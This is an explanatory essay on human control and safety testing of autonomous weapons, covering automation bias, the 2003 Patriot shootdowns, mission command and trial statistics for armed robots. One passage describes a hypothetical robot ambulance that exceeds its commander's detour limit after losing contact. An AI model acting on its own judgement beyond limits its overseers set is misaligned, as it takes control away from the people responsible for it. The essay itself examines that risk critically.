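Distance also has advantages. An operator in a bunker is safer than a sentry, can replay the video and can ask a colleague for a second opinion. The Ukrainian operators who accepted a surrender after reading a cardboard sign supplied understanding that their machines lacked. But the team behind the 2021 Kabul strike had the same advantages and still made a mistake.

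### Automation bias

When software makes recommendations, the operator has to judge the software as well as the scene. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, about 65% of responses followed it, although the gauges were always accurate and contradicted it. The participants were not trained pilots, but they had been told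 the gauges were reliable.

A more recent experiment simulated the decision to kill more closely. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues briefly showed people images of enemies and civilians, then asked them to say which of the two one image had shown and decide whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot then gave random advice. Participants reversed their judgement in most cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They knew the advice could be wrong, but they were also unsure of what they had seen, as operators with poor situational awareness often are.

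Training may help, but a little knowledge may not be enough. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with or without advice. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, whereas air defence crews practise for months.

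Some arithmetic shows what this does to human supervision. Let e be the share of a machine's recommendations that are wrong, b the share that the operator accepts without checking, and m the share of errors that even a real check misses. The share of wrong recommendations that get through is

e × (b + (1 − b) × m)

If 5% of recommendations are wrong and a check misses a tenth of the errors, an operator who checks every recommendation lets through errors in 0.5% of cases. An operator who accepts 60% of recommendations unchecked lets through errors in 3.2% of cases, more than six times as many. This assumes operators are no more likely to check a wrong recommendation than a right one. An operator who recognised doubtful cases and checked those would do much better.

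### Taking over after long watching

Attention also fades when nothing happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that people who only monitor a system notice trouble later and take longer to intervene, because they first have to rebuild their understanding of the situation. Over months, they may also lose the skills they would need. Simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations that require a person to intervene are hard to rehearse.

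An American general asked Hawley's laboratory about Patriot crews who had shot down two friendly aircraft. He described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, though it could also defend itself against missiles that home in on radars.

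At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the computer of a Patriot missile battery matched the aircraft's flight profile to its criteria for radar-homing missiles. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them on their screen. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both airmen instantly.

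The British board of inquiry found failures well beyond the control station. The computer's criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on radar-homing missiles from around the world rather than on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

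Training had taught the operators to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

ARI puts the time available in this case at under ten seconds. The British figure of a minute is more credible, since the board had the Tornado's data recorder and the witness statements. With a minute available, the crew mainly lacked information and a reason to doubt the screen, whereas ten seconds would suggest that they mainly lacked time.

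Two days later, a Patriot battery misidentified an American F-16 and locked its radar on to it. This led the pilot to mistake the battery for an enemy one and fire a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. Ding (2024) quotes a pilot's complaint that Patriots had been locking on to friendly aircraft "on a regular basis".

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. According to US Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, the command centre also designated it as a missile, and another battery reported the same thing seconds later. Each report made the other units more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

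Hawley gives a different account of that order. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system could fire. When a missile track appeared, the officer at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

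In Hawley's account, there was no Iraqi missile. Interference between radars had created a false track, and when the Patriot missile reached the area and switched on its seeker, it found the F/A-18. This would explain why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile, which the official summary does not. Either way, the agreement between the batteries was poor evidence of a missile. According to Ding, Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks", so a second battery could repeat the first one's error instead of catching it.

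### What the investigations blamed

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged all nine missile engagements successful or probably successful. It also counted 41,000 coalition flights, so the system shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights. Despite that low rate, mistakes made up a large share of engagements because there were so few real targets.

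The investigators disagreed about how much to blame the crews. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the crew who hit the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case, which Hawley thought unfair. Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the board's recommendation may not have been followed.

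An Army briefing criticised the operators' skills but traced the weakness to their training. For 12 years the Army had taught Patriot officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army board also criticised training that relied on rote drills.

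The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, along with better identification equipment and links between air defence systems. It said a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, because the poor identification equipment gave them little information with which to overrule the computer. He puts more weight on decisions made years earlier, when contractors designed the system and consulted operators only after major changes had become too expensive. Testers had already found that a Patriot could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor taught crews about it.

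These positions can be reconciled. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could already refuse to fire, so more control would not have helped them. They needed information from outside the Patriot, such as the planned route of returning aircraft, and training to look for it. Control mattered more directly in the F/A-18 case, because the officer apparently launched a missile without intending to.

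The *Vincennes* disaster may have involved a similar problem with displays. Ding describes evidence that the ship's computer gave the Iranian airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, then reused the old number for an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If so, crew members who asked about the old number would have received data on the descending American aircraft, while the airliner was actually climbing.

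People still make such mistakes with newer equipment. In December 2024, an American cruiser shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* covers several accidents, including this one.

### The person as a fail-safe

The operator can still be useful. Scharre argues that people and machines fail in different ways, so each can catch some of the other's errors. A machine may work better than a person in the conditions its designers expected but fail badly outside them. A person can notice that the situation has changed and do something that no instruction covers.

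He puts most weight on what happens after an error. If a weapon must wait for approval before each attack, a person can stop it before a bad attack or after the first one. A weapon that needs no approval could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. The argument depends on people being able to recognise a malfunction and interrupt it, not on their making fewer mistakes than machines.

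Scharre therefore prefers "centaur" teams, in which software does the tracking and steering and a person approves the targets. This division works less well if the software also selects what the person sees, because the person's judgement then depends on that selection.

Jamming can cut a robot off completely from its remote operator. If the robot needs approval to fire, it must then hold fire; otherwise, it operates without its human fail-safe. Even with a perfect link, the shortest engagements, such as intercepting a rocket from 100 metres away, leave the operator no time to intervene.

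In such cases people can still decide beforehand where a weapon may operate, as the crews of automatic defences do. According to Scharre, they must then be able to predict what the weapon will do there, including how it will fail.

### Command instead of control

Advocates of *meaningful human control* want a person to have enough information, time and power to intervene in an attack. Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that its definitions tend to share: trained operators, a practical way to intervene, predictable systems and clear accountability. In 2026 they proposed replacing the concept with *meaningful human command*. They argue that continuous control depends on a radio link the enemy will attack, and that it loses the speed armies want from autonomy.

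Their model is *mission command*, a long-established way of leading soldiers. A commander states the mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In their fictional evacuation, the robot must ask before taking any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey.

The robot ambulance's message about the 7% detour does not get through at first, but the robot goes ahead because the wounded soldier needs surgery. The commander approves afterwards. This is sensible for an ambulance, since a robot that waited for a signal might let its passenger die.

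The same step would be alarming in an armed robot. When the vehicle lost its link, it gained more freedom and used it to exceed a limit its commander had set. It also had to decide which of the commander's wishes mattered most. A weapon that reasoned this way about a forbidden target would need the understanding that human involvement was supposed to supply.

Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding, the commander's intent and initiative apply only partly. Their proposal is better at describing how commanders might use capable robots than how to build them. It seems ready for some supply and evacuation work, but using it for weapons would depend on machines that can recognise when an order no longer fits the facts.

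### A legal minimum and its costs

In *Military and killer robots*, the international campaign Stop Killer Robots calls for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force. The campaign accepts armed machines that operate under such control, and argues that armies can have greater precision without giving up that control. But it doubts that a supervisor who can cancel attacks would understand enough to use that power, given the amount of data and the speed of events.

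ARI's proposal for a minimum five-second delay is more modest. It would make human approval the default in the United States and require a justification for each exception. Commanders who waived the delay would have to notify Congress. ARI also wants developers to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon buys it, because operators cannot correct for weaknesses they don't know about.

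The five seconds in such a law would not have saved the Tornado in 2003, when its attackers had about a minute, or the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down roughly four minutes after detecting it. ARI acknowledges that time is not enough without training and good displays. Requiring explicit approval of each shot might have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, if Hawley is right that nobody meant to fire. But ARI would exempt urgent defensive systems, which could well include a Patriot facing a ballistic missile.

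The main objection to the minimum is that it would slow robots down and leave them idle when their communication links fail. Hepworth and colleagues raise this objection to continuous control in general, and ARI concedes that jamming is the strongest argument for autonomy. An enemy who accepted no such limit could attack during the delay.

The Army encountered a version of this drawback in Iraq. After a Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that procedure, so the order in effect put the Patriots out of action. It prevented further shootdowns of friendly aircraft, but the troops on the ground were lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

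## Proving a robot safe enough for a given environment

Before an army sends a robot somewhere, it needs to know how often the robot will fail there. Testers can measure some faults quickly, such as how often a track comes off, by driving the robot in a muddy field for a few weeks. It is much harder to show that an armed robot almost never attacks the wrong person, because such attacks should be rare, conditions keep changing and the enemy has reasons to provoke mistakes.

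### Why test results do not carry over to battle

*Verification* establishes that a system meets its written requirements, and *validation* establishes that it works as intended. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017) calls for both before anyone trusts an autonomous weapon. A robot can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if the requirement is to detect a standing adult at 300 metres, a detector that misses everyone lying in a ditch still meets it.

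Even a careful test measures average performance in situations the testers chose, but in battle the enemy chooses many of the situations. Suppose a sentry robot misses only intruders who crawl under a wet blanket, and one intruder in 10,000 does so during the trials. The measured miss rate is then 1 in 10,000. Once the enemy learns the trick, nearly every intruder will use it, and the miss rate will rise to nearly 100% even though the robot hasn't changed. Hall, an analyst for the US Joint Staff, wrote that operators found it increasingly difficult to predict how a system would perform against an adaptive adversary. Testers can pay people to look for such tricks, but the enemy has more time and a stronger motive to find them.

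The robot itself also changes. According to Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, AI models benefit from retraining on current data from the war, but the testing required for a review can take longer than developing the next version. They add that small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. An engineer who retrains a detector to see through new camouflage therefore can't assume that it still recognises a tractor. Rerunning the old tests will show whether old faults have returned, but it may miss new ones.

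### The first-generation problem

Some errors show up only in use, which Lin and colleagues described as the *first-generation problem*. Software companies release trial versions, but customers still find errors after the official launch, which the company then corrects. An error in an armed robot may be discovered when it kills someone. Lin and colleagues considered it unjustifiable to deploy robots before anyone had an idea of the risk to non-combatants, but conceded that an army might have to "use the first deaths to determine the level of risk".

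A stop button does not solve this, because a supervisor presses it only after something has gone wrong. Lin and colleagues instead proposed testing in stages, starting in artificial environments without people. The robot would have to pass increasingly difficult tests and would meet civilians only at the end. They thought this could justify confidence in the robot, but never certainty.

Staged testing works better for driving and aiming than for decisions about people. Testers cannot learn on an empty range how a robot treats a frightened family. They can hire actors, but actors know that the gun is unloaded, so they may not run as frightened people do. The final stage of testing is therefore still partly an experiment on civilians, who have not agreed to take part. Lin and colleagues note that the law of war does not even entitle these civilians to know about the risk.

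Armies could gather some of the evidence more safely by running targeting software on robots that people control, recording what it would have attacked, and comparing this with what the operators did. The software could not hurt anyone, and Ukraine's thousands of missions a month would yield a large record. But the comparison would be only as good as the operators' judgement, and people may behave differently once robots start shooting by themselves.

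### How many clean trials it takes

Assume that a robot has the same unknown probability p of attacking wrongly in every encounter, and that encounters are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly ask for 95% confidence, so they look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

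p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes a series of independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than about 1% of encounters. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 such trials, which would take 600 days at 50 realistic trials a day. If the robot fails once during testing, the total number of trials needed rises to about 47,000.

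Requiring a robot to make no more than one wrongful attack per 10,000 encounters is reasonable. At that rate, 500 robots that each met 20 people a day would still make an average of one wrongful attack every day.

The test can also fail robots that are safe enough. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000 is twice as safe as required, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To make such robots more likely to pass, an army has to run more trials and allow a few failures, or accept less confidence in the result.

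The formula also assumes that the trials are representative of real use. If testers stage 100 scenes 300 times each, they will have 30,000 runs. But software tends to give the same answer to the same scene, so those runs provide little more evidence than 100 trials would, and the upper bound is about 3%. Even representative trials include few examples of rare situations. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a surrender, 30,000 trials will include about 30 surrenders. If the robot handles all 30 correctly, testers can conclude only that it attacks fewer than about one in ten people who surrender.

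An army that retrained its software every week and repeated the whole series of trials for each version would need to run nearly 4,300 trials a day, which is practical only in computer simulation.

### What simulation can and cannot add

Simulation makes it easier to test a robot on events that are rare or too dangerous to stage with real people. Testers can run 30,000 simulated surrenders overnight, vary the light and weather in each, and repeat them all after an update. They can also simulate children running towards a gun. When the robot fails, engineers can replay the scene and look for the cause.

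Passing is weaker evidence, because the result applies only to situations that the simulator represents faithfully. If c is the share of real encounters that it does represent,

real failure rate = c × (failure rate in simulation) + (1 − c) × (failure rate in everything else)

A robot that never fails in a simulator covering 99% of real encounters could still fail in 10% of the rest. Its real failure rate would then be 1 in 1,000, ten times the target. A hundred million more simulated runs would not reveal this, because the missing 1% consists of things that no programmer thought to include, such as the hot radiators that a sensor mistakes for people in Holland Michel's example. The simulated civilians also behave as programmers expect civilians to behave.

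Testers can partly check a simulator by staging a few hundred scenes on a real range, recreating them in the simulator, and comparing the robot's decisions. If the decisions differ, the testers should either correct the simulator or stop relying on it for that kind of scene. Simulation can then reduce the number of field trials, but testers still need field evidence to know how far to trust the simulator.

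### Which standard to apply

No test can show that a robot never fails, because a robot that has passed every trial could still fail the next one. Sparrow describes several possible standards for recognising surrender, which apply equally well to other decisions. The lowest requires a robot to match the performance of actual soldiers in the field. Because real soldiers are sometimes negligent, a stricter standard requires it to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check. The strictest requires near perfection. In its favour, Sparrow argues that human senses and minds are limited while machine performance has no obvious ceiling, and that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked at all.

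He leaves the choice open but thinks anyone who judges by consequences should prefer the lowest standard, since a robot that beats it reduces the harm of war. Lin and colleagues take this view and would accept a robot once extensive testing showed that its mistakes were on average no worse than the typical soldier's.

The middle standard seems the most defensible. Armies already tell their soldiers to make every reasonable effort, and buying a machine should not reduce what an army owes to the people the machine encounters. Requiring near perfection would keep out robots that could save lives. But the middle standard is hard to apply because nobody has measured how an ideally careful soldier performs.

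In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood objects to assessing a robot separately from the people who use it. He gives the example of a rifle, which jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest. A trained marine who keeps sand out of the breech may still get better results in the desert than a novice gets in a laboratory. A robot's results likewise depend on the people who maintain it, know its limits and decide where to send it. Wood would therefore compare soldiers who use the robot with soldiers who do the same task with ordinary weapons.

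He applies the same reasoning to missiles like the Harpy that home in on radio signals. If one hits a civilian transmitter, it has worked predictably, and he blames the people who fired it where civilians were transmitting.

Wood's comparison can favour the robot. A drone that clears a trench may be worse than an infantryman at recognising surrender, but if the army would otherwise shell the trench, the drone has to do better than artillery, which cannot recognise surrender at all. The comparison can also count against a robot that does well in laboratory tests but is used by a tired crew who accept whatever it recommends.

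An army could abuse this method by always comparing the robot with the least discriminate alternative. Almost any robot seems careful compared with an artillery barrage, so it must be compared with what the unit would really have done. Blaming the user can also excuse bad design. Investigators faulted the training of the 2003 Patriot crews, but even good training could not have given them information that the system did not provide.

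### What is known about soldiers' errors

The best-known data on misconduct come from a US Army mental health team that surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. Roughly 10% admitted to mistreating non-combatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Fifty-five percent of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

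These answers are disturbing, and the true figures may be worse, since respondents were admitting to offences. The answers support the claim that a machine without anger would avoid some abuses. But they don't show how often soldiers shot people they had mistaken for fighters, the error that most worries critics of robots.

The survey also counted people, whereas a robot trial counts encounters. If each soldier met 5,000 civilians during a tour, and one soldier in ten mistreated one of them once, the rate would be one in 50,000 encounters. By the rule of three, showing that a robot did better would take 150,000 trials with no mistreatment. Repeat offenders would raise the human rate, but the average soldier may still be much harder to beat than a 10% rate would be.

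Figures on mistaken identity are patchier. In the 1991 Gulf War, American fire killed 35 of the 146 American troops who died in action, or 24%. That is a share of deaths, not of decisions to shoot, and it was high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. No army counts the times a soldier considered firing and rightly held back, so the human error rate can't be calculated. A robot could log every such decision, which might make it look worse than soldiers whose near misses aren't recorded.

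Human performance also depends on procedures. American commanders said that after they changed their procedures, the number of Iraqi civilians their troops killed at checkpoints and near convoys fell from about one a day in 2005 to about one a week in 2006. A robot that would have killed fewer civilians than the soldiers did in 2005 might still have killed more than they did in 2006.

Lower error rates do not guarantee less harm. If robots halved the number of wrongful attacks per patrol but their low cost led an army to run three times as many patrols, the total number of wrongful attacks would rise by half.

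### Five environments compared

*Stop Saying "AI"* argues that whether a system's use is permissible rarely depends on the system alone, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more. The table compares five settings for armed robots.

| Environment | Civilians | Clutter | Communications | Time to decide | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater and open sea | Almost none underwater; merchant and fishing crews above | Low | Very poor underwater, fair above | Often minutes or more | A whole crew, perhaps a neutral one |
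| Air defence | None in closed airspace; airliners elsewhere | Low, apart from decoys | Usually good | Seconds to minutes | Everyone aboard an aircraft |
| Depopulated front line | Few, but rarely none | High: ruins, wrecks, trees | Often jammed | Seconds to minutes | Remaining residents, surrendering soldiers, friendly troops |
| Guarded perimeter | Occasional trespassers | Low and familiar | Good, by cable | Seconds to minutes | One or a few people |
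| City | Many | Very high | Broken up by buildings | Often seconds | Families and other bystanders |

Military targets are easiest to distinguish from civilian ones in underwater combat. Sparrow points out that civilian objects could hardly ever be mistaken for an enemy submarine, and that every ship has its own acoustic signature. A submarine can surrender by surfacing and flying a white flag, which software could plausibly recognise. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so underwater robots also need autonomy more than most. Mistakes should be rare, but one that sank a neutral submarine might kill a hundred people and bring another country into the war.

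It is harder to prove a robot safe on the surface of the sea. In 1904 Russian warships fired on British trawlers in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. A modern system could compare radar and sound with the identification signals that merchant ships transmit, but a smuggler or a frightened captain may switch those signals off.

Whether an air defence battery is acceptably safe can depend on whether the government has closed the airspace. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down an airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board, after mistaking it for a cruise missile. Iran was expecting an American attack but had not stopped civil flights. An automatic system with the same data could have made the same mistake, but an order to ground the airliners would have prevented it. The case for automatic fire is stronger when there is very little time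 to react, as with the Phalanx, but only where someone has already made sure that there are few harmless objects in the sky.

A major advantage of a guarded perimeter is that engineers can test the robot where it will work. Its camera faces the same fence every day, so a year of trials covers the local seasons, animals and angles of the sun. Lin and colleagues would allow armed sentry robots in such zones if warnings and barriers kept out accidental trespassers. They compare the risk to that of guard dogs, but this understates it, since a dog cannot kill someone several hundred metres away.

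The presumption that every intruder is an enemy can also be wrong. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the fences into South Korea and knocked on the door of a barracks to defect. The human sentries had not noticed him. A robot would probably have detected him and, if it followed the presumption, killed him. Automatic detection suits a perimeter, but a cable to the guardroom would let a person decide whether to fire with little delay, so there is little reason to automate that decision.

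Cities combine most of the difficulties. Fighters may wear ordinary clothes, and civilians usually outnumber them, so even a low false-alarm rate means that most of the people identified as targets are civilians. Walls block radio signals and hide people until they are a few metres away. There is no public evidence that an autonomous weapon attacking people in a city would make fewer terrible mistakes than soldiers do. A remotely controlled armed robot may pass Wood's comparison, however, if it can wait at a doorway where a frightened soldier would throw a grenade, the radio link holds, and the operator can see enough.

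### Zones cleared of civilians

The depopulated front line looks like the natural place to start using military robots on land. Lin and colleagues suggested deploying them there in "kill boxes", where commanders loosen the rules of engagement. Friendly troops would stay out or wear a device that identifies them. Robots could then gain experience where mistakes would do less harm, which would ease the first-generation problem.

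The main objection is that such zones rarely stay clear. In March 2023, after months of fighting, the Ukrainian government said that nearly 4,000 civilians, including 38 children, were still in Bakhmut, a city of about 70,000 before the war. Some people are too old or ill to leave, and others return for relatives or animals. In Vietnam, many villagers stayed in or returned to areas that American commanders had declared free-fire zones. Civilians who ignore a warning to leave keep their legal protection.

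The presumption that a zone is empty of civilians becomes less reliable the longer a robot operates there. If there is a 2% chance each day that civilians enter an empty zone, the chance that it is still empty after 45 days, the time one Ukrainian machine-gun robot held its position, is 0.98⁴⁵, or about 40%. For an assault that lasts two hours, the chance that civilians arrive is below 0.2%. A commander who has just searched a trench line by drone can therefore rely on the presumption for an afternoon, but would need to search again during a month-long deployment.

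Kill boxes are also poor places to test robots for use elsewhere. A robot that spends a year among people who are nearly all enemy soldiers will build up a long record of hitting soldiers but almost no evidence about how it treats civilians. Success there would justify using it in similar zones, but not in a town.

### Supply and evacuation

Unarmed robots need a different test because their most common failure is not reaching their destination. Armies can accept far more of these failures and can measure them with far fewer trials. About 30 runs without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that a robot completes at least 90% of its missions on a given kind of route. Tests still have to cover collisions, since a heavy self-driving vehicle can run over a pedestrian, and a robot loaded with explosives should be tested as an armed robot.

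Evacuation is more complicated because the passenger bears the risk. In a hypothetical case, a robot has a 20% chance of being destroyed on the way back with the casualty it carries, while four stretcher-bearers and their casualty would each face a 5% risk of death. The robot would average 0.20 deaths per trip and the stretcher party 0.25, but the wounded soldier's own risk would be four times as high with the robot. A commander could reasonably choose the robot even though the soldier could reasonably object. When no stretcher party can get through, the robot only has to give the casualty a better chance of survival than leaving him where he is.

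### What governments require

No treaty specifies how many trials an autonomous weapon must pass. On 21 November 2026, a United Nations arms conference in Geneva gave government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument on such weapons, but Jurist reports that the conference left open whether it would be legally binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" in the text after Russia objected.

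Since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton, US policy has required lawyers to review whether each new weapon could be used lawfully. Autonomous weapons also fall under Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last reissued in January 2023. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three before fielding. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep to the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

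The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not itself put a number on "sufficient confidence". It also requires a new approval if the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This requirement addresses distribution shift directly, but officials must still decide whether a week's retraining counts as a substantial change.

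Systems that need no senior review include weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. The Patriot's record shows that the second exemption covers some dangerous systems. The directive does not cover unarmed robots. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that an earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

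Crowell & Moring warned in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) that the update to these rules ordered in June could radically alter the American approach. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 text as current on 23 September.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's central testing office, that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support, saying that the office duplicated other work. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes this office responsible for overseeing standards for realistic tests and judging whether the weapons under its oversight meet them. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own testers, so total capacity has fallen by much less than half, but those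 testers work for the services that want the weapons.

The demand for testing is likely to grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new headquarters for unmanned forces is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists include career fields for robotics, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) describes a separate memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones.

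Wood and Hamilton want to place legal and military advisers inside weapons companies to speed up reviews without weakening them. Review would then run alongside development instead of starting at the end, when a defect may force engineers to redo several versions. Companies would decide whether to use the advisers, so careless ones might choose not to. Even companies that used them would mainly avoid rework, because they would still need as many trials to show that a failure is rare.
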